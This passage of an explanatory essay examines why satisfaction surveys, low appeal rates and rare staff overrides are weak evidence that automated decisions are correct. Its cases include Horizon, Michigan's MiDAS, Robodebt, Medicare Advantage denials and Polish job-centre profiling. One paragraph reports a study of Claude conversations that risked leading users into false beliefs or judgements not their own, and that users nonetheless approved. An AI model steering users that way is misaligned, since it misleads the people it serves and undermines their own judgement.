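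Arguing from so large a total also has a more general problem. Suppose 3,000 of the three million accounts show a serious unexplained shortfall, and bugs caused 1,000 of those. Bugs have then affected only one account in 3,000, but they caused one in three of the serious unexplained shortfalls, and someone who has such a shortfall needs the second figure. For a sub-postmaster accused of theft, the contract that mattered was "any shortfall on the screen is real", and the millions of accounts that balanced were almost no evidence about that.

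Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The original version was not remotely robust. Its 2010 replacement still had a significant number of defects, although a later version was much better.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office knew there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability when it brought the prosecutions. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by legislation in 2024. In July 2025 the chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, which concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. Yet the Post Office maintained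 throughout that system's life that its data was always accurate.

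## Whether dependence changes what people say

A survey of people who have to use a system reaches the unhappy users who would otherwise have left. But it is only useful if being unable to leave hasn't changed their opinions or made them afraid to answer honestly.

Suppose a benefits agency introduces an AI system to set payments, and a claimant thinks it works badly. Because the claimant can't avoid the system, they may gradually decide that it isn't so bad, which psychologists call rationalisation. Or they may resent having no choice and judge the system more harshly than it deserves, which psychologists call reactance. Or they may still think it works badly but tick "satisfied" because they fear the agency will hold a complaint against them. Rationalisation and concealment raise satisfaction scores, while reactance lowers them. An anonymous survey may reduce concealment, but it can't correct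 for rationalisation, because the claimant's opinion has changed.

### Restrictions that might still be stopped

Psychologists have had evidence of both rationalisation and reactance for decades. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and permanent, and react against it when there is still a chance it won't take effect.

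In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

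Students who thought the change was certain viewed it more favourably than the first group did, and those who thought a vote could still stop it viewed it less favourably. The standardised effects, where 0 means no difference, were 0.26 and −0.18, and the second narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among frequent drivers the effects were 0.41 and −0.40, while infrequent drivers showed neither effect. If the same is true of AI systems, the people who depend on a system most will have the most distorted opinions of it.

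Laurin and colleagues also tested whether the students had simply assumed that a law certain to pass must be a good one. They asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, set in the United States for half of them and in India for the other half. People attached less importance to phoning while driving when the American ban was certain to pass than when the Indian ban was, and more when the American ban was uncertain than when the Indian ban was. They had the same information about the ban's prospects in both countries, so the difference must have come from whether the ban would affect them. But each of the eight groups in the study had only about 32 people, which is small for measuring differences of this kind.

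Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, examined whether feeling trapped changes people's opinions on unrelated matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian women read either that leaving Canada would become easier or that it would become harder. They then read about gender inequality in Canada, including a 20% gap in starting salaries. The women who read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a systemic problem with the country. With about 14 women in each group, the experiment could give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

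Another of the three experiments found a similar effect when the system was the participants' own university. Of these cases, this is the closest to a public service, since students depend on their university and can't easily transfer. By analogy, claimants who think an AI system is permanent might blame a wrong payment on how they filled in the form instead of on the system.

### Before and after a rule takes effect

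*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) examined real restrictions, and its first study concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 the following week, and the second group was more positive about it. The groups were small and made up of different people recruited through Facebook, so the second group may have liked the ban more all along.

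The second study avoided this problem by surveying the same people twice. First, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in places where the province was about to ban it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Then 127 of them answered again just before the ban and 121 just after it. The first group's answers hadn't changed. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the second group now said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had originally reported. Laurin interprets this as people adjusting their memories so that the ban would bother them less. Surveys that ask captive users how a system has harmed them may be distorted in the same way, because people can rationalise their answers even to factual questions.

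In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in December 2016, just before the January inauguration and within three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many became more positive as became more negative. This was true even of people who disapproved of Trump's performance at the ceremony and said they had learned nothing new. Laurin had preregistered the study's design and analysis. But the result only shows how many people shifted in each direction, and many of the shifts could have been tiny.

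Another explanation for why people warm to a new rule comes from *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, which combines survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on 4,629 more. It finds that people resent a policy more while it is planned than once it is in force, because beforehand they focus on what they personally stand to lose and think less about the benefits for society. Armin Granulo, who led the study, told the Technical University of Munich (2025) that reactance is "often only temporary". The researchers suspected that people can view a change more impartially once it is complete.

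If early resentment at having no choice distorts people's first opinion of an AI system, their later opinion may be more accurate. When satisfaction rises in the months after an agency launches a system, claimants may be rationalising, their early resentment may be wearing off, or the system may have improved. The satisfaction score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. An agency that uses the weeks before launch as its baseline is likely to see satisfaction rise even if the system never gets better.

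### How far the experiments carry over

Many psychology findings from this period have not held up. A large team including Zwaan, Nosek and Errington tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. They got statistically significant results in the same pattern as the original for 55% of the findings and, after adjusting for papers with several findings, for 49% of the papers. Laurin's experiments date from the same years, and the earlier ones had small samples, so no single one deserves much weight. The much larger study of planned and existing policies supports the idea that opposition fades, but not the idea that certainty makes people approve.

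Some related ideas have failed when other researchers tested them. FORRT, a group that catalogues replications, lists a failed replication of *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*. Two preregistered experiments in Japan by Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) found no sign of the effects the original study predicted when people feel their social system is under threat. FORRT's entry for *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* describes a large test by Brandt (2013) of the idea that disadvantaged people are especially inclined to see their society as legitimate. The average effect was mostly close to zero or in the opposite direction. Laurin had worried that poor people might be the most motivated to defend a system that treats them badly, so Brandt's result is some reassurance for anyone who surveys benefit claimants. Neither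 study repeated Laurin's own experiments.

A third replication, more relevant to employees, tested the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory predicts that people who argue for something they dislike tend to change their minds if they chose to do so, but less if someone made them, because then they have an excuse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories ran the test with nearly 4,900 participants. Most laboratories had students write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, and gave only some of them a choice. Students who wrote the essay became more favourable to the increase than students who wrote about something neutral, and having a choice made no difference. An employee whose manager tells them to present the benefits of a new AI tool could also come to like it more. This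 needn't be self-deception, because they may find good arguments for the tool while preparing.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and most measured what people thought of a restriction, not how well a service worked. A claimant might accept that the system is compulsory and still notice that it has paid £50 too little, an error that is harder to rationalise than a lower speed limit. Laurin and colleagues expect some restrictions to be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise. Captive users can stay dissatisfied, as the call-centre staff who hated Siebel did. Rationalisation probably raises some captive users' scores, especially where the facts are vague, but nobody has measured by how much for an AI system.

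A survey's wording may also influence which reaction it picks up. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A questionnaire that begins by asking claimants whether they had any alternative might therefore get a lower satisfaction score than one that asks this at the end. An agency that wants to compare scores over time should keep the question order the same.

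### Trust in a doctor the patient chose

Research on patients' trust in doctors suggests that having no choice could lower the trust people report. Cofta cites a 2001 study by Kao and colleagues in which patients who could choose their primary care physician generally expressed more trust than patients who were assigned one. Cofta concludes that having a choice affects trust even if the doctor is no more trustworthy.

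That may be right, but the same difference could arise without any psychological effect. Suppose each patient would trust half of the doctors in a town. Of 100 patients with an assigned doctor, 50 will trust theirs. If another 100 can switch once, the 50 who distrust their first doctor will leave, and 25 of them will trust their second. In this group, 75 patients now trust their doctor, although the doctors are the same and nobody's judgement has changed. Patients with a choice may also find better doctors, in which case some of their extra trust is warranted.

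To isolate the effect of choice, researchers could let a random half of patients pick between doctors they knew nothing about, and assign the rest at random. Both groups would have equally good doctors on average, so any difference in trust before the first appointment would come from choosing. Without such a test, researchers cannot safely compare a compulsory AI system's trust score with that of a product people chose. The compulsory system might score lower because it is worse, because its unhappy users cannot leave and so are still surveyed, or because people trust what they have chosen.

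### What people tell an interviewer

People sometimes tell an interviewer that they distrust a technology they feel obliged to use. Gentry, Nichele and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 people in 2023 for *I don't trust it, but I have to trust it*. Eight of them reported a diagnosis of psychosis or depression. Before the interview, each participant spent 20 minutes on an online brain-training exercise with automated feedback. Twelve said they didn't trust the internet but kept using it, or that they accepted cookie settings they were uncomfortable with. The researchers found no difference in attitudes between people with and without a diagnosis.

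Some of the twelve gave convenience as the reason, which doesn't show that they were unable to opt out. Others felt that they would miss out on things they needed. One said they had to "in a way trust it" to do what they wanted to do. Another compared agreeing to terms online with agreeing to hand over money at gunpoint.

Gentry and colleagues conclude that the same paradox applies to online healthcare, but most of the examples they quote are about cookies and websites in general. The interviews are more useful for interpreting survey answers. The person who says they have to trust the internet "in a way" means something close to reliance, but might well answer yes to "do you trust online services?" A survey could avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether people expect the service to get things right and whether they would use something else if they could.

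These interviewees also had little reason to hide their views, since they were talking to university researchers who had no power over them. Benefit applicants have more reason to be guarded with a caseworker. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who had applied for food benefits in the United States and had been refused at least once. Stigma kept some applicants from fully disclosing their finances, and hostile caseworkers made people feel like criminals. Applicants also had practical reasons to be careful, because someone who fails to report a change in their circumstances can lose the benefit or face fraud charges.

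The applicants then tried an assistant that Jo and colleagues had built from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and the official policy manual. It answered questions about the programme but didn't decide cases. Participants expected that people would ask such an assistant more openly, and one said they would feel "watched less". This is the closest evidence here to showing concealment, but it concerns what people disclose when they ask for help, not whether they exaggerate their satisfaction. The sample was also unusual, since all ten participants came from a Reddit forum about food benefits and nine had at least a bachelor's degree.

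The applicants' trust in the assistant wasn't necessarily warranted, because they often preferred it to a caseworker, or a caseworker to it, without clear evidence of how well either performed. Jo and colleagues recommend that agencies publish performance figures so that people can make a more informed choice. Applicants who felt less watched with the assistant also may not have been, since an agency can store every question people type into a chatbot. If applicants learned that the agency was storing their questions, they might become as guarded with the assistant as they are with caseworkers.

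### Satisfaction next to payment errors

Researchers can check for these biases by comparing what claimants say with how accurately an agency pays them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions surveys its claimants and also re-checks claims each year. Its re-check found that 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims were paid the wrong amount, regardless of who was at fault.

Suppose that out of 100 Universal Credit claimants, 80 say they are satisfied and 24 have a wrong payment. The 20 dissatisfied claimants could all be among those 24, which would make dissatisfaction an excellent sign of error and leave only four people with a wrong payment who say they are satisfied. Or all 24 could say they are satisfied, and the 20 dissatisfied claimants could all be getting the right amount. The two published totals would be the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show whether claimants notice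 errors or report them honestly.

Following both figures over time helps only if the changes are large. If every additional family affected by the four-point rise in underpaid Disability Living Allowance claims had noticed and become dissatisfied, satisfaction would have fallen by only four points. If a quarter of them had, it would have fallen by one point. A random survey of 1,000 people with a score of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, so it could easily miss a one-point fall.

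The department would learn much more by surveying the claimants whose payments it had just re-checked. It could then see what share of underpaid people were satisfied and how that compared with people on the right amount. But these claimants have a strong reason to be polite, because they have just been through an interview that could have ended their benefit. An outside organisation would have to ask the questions, match the answers to the payment results and give the department only the totals.

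Even this wouldn't show that being unable to opt out was the cause, because people who can leave also give high ratings to things that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that risked leading users to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions they might not stand by. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did conversations in general.

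The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Approval fell below the usual rate if people had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but it stayed high if they had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it. People who regret an action know that something went wrong, but they usually can't tell when a belief they hold is false. The ratings come only from users who chose to give one. Still, these users could easily have gone to another assistant, and even their approval was a poor guide to whether the conversation was good for them. Captive claimants who are satisfied with a system that underpays them may simply not know that it does, rather than be rationalising or afraid.

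### When a quarter of the dissatisfied say they are satisfied

Correcting a survey for concealed dissatisfaction is easier than detecting the concealment. Suppose 60 out of 100 claimants are satisfied and 40 are not, but a quarter of the dissatisfied tell the survey that they are satisfied. The survey will count 60 + 10 = 70 satisfied people. If the agency knew that a quarter of dissatisfied claimants were concealing their view, it could divide the 30 who admit to being dissatisfied by three-quarters to get the true number, 40.

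Resentment could hide the error completely. If a sixth of the satisfied claimants report dissatisfaction because they resent having no choice, the survey counts ten fewer satisfied people and shows 60%, which is correct only because the two errors cancel out.

Concealment also makes good and bad systems look more alike. If true satisfaction is 90% with a good system and 60% with a bad one, and a quarter of the dissatisfied users of each say they are satisfied, a survey will show 92.5% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, and a satisfied answer goes from being 1.5 times as likely under the good system to about 1.3 times. Dissatisfied answers become rarer but remain as informative as before, because they are still four times as likely under the bad system (30% against 7.5%, compared with 40% against 10% without concealment).

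Comparing agencies by reported satisfaction can rank the worse one first when people fear it more. Suppose one agency satisfies 70% of its claimants, and a tenth of the others say they are satisfied anyway. Its reported satisfaction will be 73%. If a more feared agency satisfies only 60%, but four in ten of its dissatisfied claimants say they are satisfied, its reported satisfaction will be 76%.

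Anonymity should reduce this error if claimants believe they have it. A survey that arrives through the account someone uses to manage their benefit won't feel anonymous, even if the agency removes names afterwards. Claimants may also worry that their age, office and type of benefit are enough to identify them, so the survey should ask for few personal details. Promises won't convince everyone. One of the people Gentry and colleagues interviewed, who had experienced psychosis, said an assurance of honesty from the researchers would have made no difference.

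Independent interviewers help for the same reason, and they also let the agency measure the problem. The agency can send its own survey to a random half of a sample of claimants and have a university or charity send the same questions to the other half. If 70% of the first half and 60% of the second say they are satisfied, the ten-point gap estimates how much the agency's name adds to its score. The estimate will be too low if some claimants don't believe that the interviewer is independent. The two halves also need similar response rates, since otherwise the gap may only reflect who replied.

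Indirect questions protect people even from the interviewer. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "dissatisfied" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. The interviewer can't tell whether a particular "dissatisfied" answer is true or came from the coin, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If 40% of 1,000 claimants are dissatisfied, about 500 will get heads and say "dissatisfied", and about 200 of the other 500 will say it because it is true. The researcher subtracts the expected 500 from the 700 "dissatisfied" answers and concludes that 200 out of 500, or 40%, are dissatisfied. The coin adds random variation, so the survey needs about 3.5 times as many people to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

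The method also depends on people following the instructions. If 50 of the 500 people who get heads are too nervous to say "dissatisfied" as instructed, the estimate falls from 40% to 30%, the same error the direct question produced.

Asking people to count the true statements in a list is easier to explain. Researchers give half the sample four harmless statements, such as "I have a bank account", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four and a fifth, "I am dissatisfied with how the system decided my case". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people are dissatisfied. The four harmless statements must rarely all be true of the same person, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that they are dissatisfied.

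These methods help only when people are hiding their opinions. A claimant who has come to approve of a bad system, or who never noticed that it made a mistake, will express approval even when guaranteed anonymity. For these claimants, an agency would do better to ask about specific events soon after they happen and compare the answers with its own records, which don't change as people get used to the system.

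## Whether few appeals, complaints or overrides mean acceptance

People who can't leave a service can still complain or appeal, and staff can sometimes override a system's output. When few of them do, organisations tend to conclude that people accept the decisions and that the decisions are sound. In January 2017 Australia's social services minister, Christian Porter, defended an automated debt-recovery scheme by pointing out that 169,000 letters had produced only 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16%. A court later found the scheme's method unlawful, and in 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied on it.

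### What appeals can prove

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 100 people appeal, and reviewers correctly overturn 80 of those refusals and uphold 20. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so the agency's error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all were wrong.

If people appeal a share *a* of decisions and reviewers correctly overturn a share *r* of those, the error rate lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so a higher overturn rate moves the range upwards, but only a higher appeal rate narrows it.

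People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% overturn rate can't be applied to all 1,000 refusals. The 900 people who didn't appeal can't be counted as satisfied either, because some may have been wrongly refused without noticing, or noticed and done nothing about it.

Re-checking a random sample of the unappealed cases largely solves the problem. If 5% of the sample were wrongly refused, that suggests about 45 wrong refusals among all the unappealed cases. Added to the 80 already known, they give an overall error rate of about 12.5%. With that result, a sample of 400 would be enough to narrow the estimated overall rate from between 8% and 98% to between about 11% and 14%.

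### Michigan reviews its fraud findings

Michigan is one of the few states that reviewed decisions nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS, which was not AI in today's sense, decided whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. Michigan Public (2016), a radio network, reported that the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal and that many people had never received notice of the accusation. People had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the alleged sum from their wages or tax refunds.

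The state finished its review in August 2017. The table combines the Auditor General's appeals figure with the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 4,955 | about 92% |
| Not appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
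| Not appealed, staff involved | 22,589 | 44% |

People had appealed about 7% of these cases. Based on the appeals alone, the share of wrong findings could have been anywhere from 7% to 99%. Including the review puts the share at about 72%. The Auditor General's 92% may cover a slightly different set of cases, but this hardly affects the overall share, which would be 65% even if every appeal had failed.

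These figures also show that the lack of an appeal was very weak evidence that a finding was correct. About 98% of correct findings went unappealed, but so did about 91% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Knowing that someone had not appealed would have raised the probability that the finding was correct from 28% to 30%. An appeal was much stronger evidence that a finding was wrong, since wrong findings were about 4.5 times as likely to be appealed as correct ones.

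The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS breached the contract "identifies fraud", though it was somewhat better at identifying overpayments.

Some of the reversals also came from a lack of evidence. An earlier update from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for reversing 6,872 findings in which staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefit would seem to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, and the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures,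 which employers often didn't do. A few of the people it cleared may therefore have committed fraud. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which it could have done before accusing them.

The review's first results were worse than its final ones. The agency first reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). If these were among the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone, as seems likely, the reversal rate for the rest of those cases was about 74%. Anyone who treated the first batch as typical would have overestimated the overall reversal rate, so a partial re-check needs a random sample.

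### Robodebt

Australia's scheme, now known as Robodebt, relied on the same kind of averaging and wasn't AI either. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Services Australia, which runs the benefits system, says it calculated some debts from average income when a difference remained unexplained.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits are often in and out of work.

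A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost $752 million, an average of just under $2,000 each. Many people might pay that much to end the matter even if they doubted that they owed it. Someone looking only at the repayments could not have told these people apart from those who agreed with the debt.

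Others didn't respond. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. Markers on people's files were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people from the scheme or get them extra help, but the markers often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. The agency used averaging when it had no explanation, so not answering could lead to a debt.

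Some people did appeal, and the tribunal that heard benefit cases ruled against income averaging many times. It is unclear how many people asked for a review in total, but the tribunal's reasons matter more here than the number. If an annual average can't prove what one person earned in a particular fortnight, it can't prove it for anyone else, so a single ruling on that point was evidence about every debt calculated the same way. It was much stronger evidence than a low complaint rate. But the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at this level, and the scheme continued.

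*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations included a new legal framework for automated government services that gives people a clear path to a review, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

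SBS reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reluctantly decided against recommending a compensation scheme because no set of criteria would work for everyone affected. But in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a second round of the class action.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Appeals are the main public evidence of how accurate coverage decisions are in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that about 33 million older and disabled Americans have instead of traditional Medicare. Nearly all members need their insurer's advance approval for some kinds of care. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization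 Determinations in 2024* (2026).

That amounts to about 380,000 reversed denials in one year. If every reversal corrected an error, between 9% and 98% of all denials were wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. An insurer that denies an incomplete request and approves the complete one hasn't necessarily made a mistake, though the patient has still waited longer for care.

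The data also combine denials by staff with denials that software influenced, so they can't show how often AI gets a decision wrong.

LeadingAge's *New KFF report more MA prior authorizations appeals remain successful* concludes from similar figures for 2023 that people should appeal. That is good advice for a patient who has little to lose. But the success rate of four in five covers only those who appealed, so it can't be taken as the chance that a typical denied patient would win.

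The overturn rate alone can mislead even when comparing one service with another. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and similar supplies, and won 63.9% of the time. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of the time. Equipment has the higher overturn rate, but only 1% of all equipment denials were shown to be wrong on appeal, compared with 5% of all ambulance denials.

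Newer figures are less informative in one way, because a 2024 federal rule requires insurers to publish the share of appealed denials they overturn but not the number of appeals they receive. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests. Without the number of appeals, nobody can calculate even the wide range above. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

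Overturn rates also depend on whether anyone else checks the reviewer's decision. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, has no such automatic review, and the overturn rate there was only 47%. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider their own denials more carefully. If so, their higher overturn rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

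A lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict shows how easily people can confuse an overturn rate with an error rate. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used it to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

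The 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the share of wrong denials is between 0.18% and 99.98%. The plaintiffs may well be right about the tool, but they would need other evidence, such as an independent review of a random sample of patients' records. UnitedHealth also couldn't defend the tool by pointing to the 99.8% who didn't appeal.

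### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

Staff may rarely override a system, even though they might seem better placed than claimants to catch its mistakes. From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a simple scoring system, again not AI, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed the person, entered the answers, and could change the recommended profile before approving it. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, cite official data showing that clerks changed the profile in less than 1% of cases. Later research gives a figure below 4%.

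The low number of changes may not mean that clerks agreed with the profiles, although the ministry could have presented it as at least 96% agreement from people who had just met the applicant. Clerks had to write a justification if they changed a profile but not if they accepted it. They reportedly also lacked time to think about individual cases, feared trouble with their supervisors, and assumed that the computer was objective. They couldn't check how it had reached its result because the ministry had kept the scoring formula secret.

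Some clerks who disagreed with the system changed the answers they entered until it produced the profile they wanted. These cases were recorded as clerks accepting the computer's recommendation, so the override rate understated how often staff thought the system was wrong, though nobody knows by how much.

Most earlier research attributed this kind of compliance to people's tendency to rely too much on computers. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) identifies four other influences on whether the Polish clerks supervised the system effectively: policy, their organisation, their professionalism and the technology itself. This explanation is more hopeful because an agency can change its rules and software more easily than it can change how people think.

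The formula's most basic problem was that the ministry had adjusted it to put fixed proportions of people into the three profiles, initially 20%, 60% and 20%, although the law required the help to suit each person's needs. Even an attentive clerk, dealing with one applicant at a time, could not have noticed this.

Unemployed people could do even less. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they had no right to appeal against their profile, and about a third of them were given the one that excluded them from most programmes. The appeal rate was therefore zero whether or not people accepted their profiles. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that some people tried to game the questionnaire instead. Those attempts would have been a better sign of discontent than the official statistics. The government scrapped the system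 in December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that its legal basis was inadequate.

### Call workers and a faulty score

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their system far more often. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's public records. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be taken into care, it flags the case for a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

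For part of this time, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those that shouldn't have been flagged. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except in the top range, so they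 probably investigated some families because of a database error.

The investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of those whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers may not have realised that the scores were wrong. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so a dangerous situation could have seemed dangerous to them whatever the score. Their decisions were still useful because they contained information that the faulty score lacked, but a single override was only weak evidence about the tool. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the wrong ones. If one flag in ten was wrong, an override would raise the probability that a particular flag was wrong only from 10% to about 13%. Workers also had other reasons to decline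 an investigation, such as a recent one that had already covered the same concerns.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that these workers did well because they could see the original records as well as the score, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The last advantage may be lost as new staff replace them. Someone who has always worked with a score may find it harder to notice when the score makes no sense.

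The result is also unusual. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a typical example in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate.

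Agreement is also hard to interpret because caseworkers may not have used the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. If a caseworker ignores such a score but happens to reach a decision that fits it, the records will show agreement even though the tool played no part.

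### When silence means something

A wrong decision has to pass through several stages before it shows up in the appeal figures. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 800 of them receive a letter they can understand. Of those, 400 realise that the decision is wrong, 200 feel able to do the paperwork, and 150 finish it before the deadline. Fifty then decide not to risk annoying the agency, which leaves 100 appeals. If the reviewer recognises the error in 80 of these, only 80 of the 1,000 wrong refusals lead to a successful appeal.

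An agency that wants to learn from its appeals has to find out how many people it loses at each stage. Michigan lost many at the first stage because it never notified them. Others may have received a letter that didn't tell them enough to respond. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that auditors wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. A useful notice gives the facts behind a decision as well as the result. Someone who reads "we assumed you earned $1,000 in this fortnight" can see straight away whether that's wrong.

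An appeal takes time and requires documents, even if there is no fee. Robodebt's targets needed old payslips, which are hard to get from an employer that has closed. Agencies can remove some of this work by obtaining the records themselves, or by sending cases to the next reviewer automatically, as Medicare Advantage does. People also need to know that they won't lose their current payments by appealing, and that the agency won't start collecting a disputed debt until someone has decided the appeal.

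The reviewer has to be competent and free to disagree. The formula for the range assumes that reviewers are always right. If they wrongly rejected 10 of the 20 unsuccessful appeals in the first example, the number of proven errors should be 90 instead of 80, but nobody will know. A reviewer who can only run the same calculation again will reject nearly every appeal, and the low overturn rate will look like a success.

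EDPS warns that staff may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking for a short explanation in a random sample of cases, whether or not the worker agreed with the system, so that disagreeing involves no more paperwork than agreeing.

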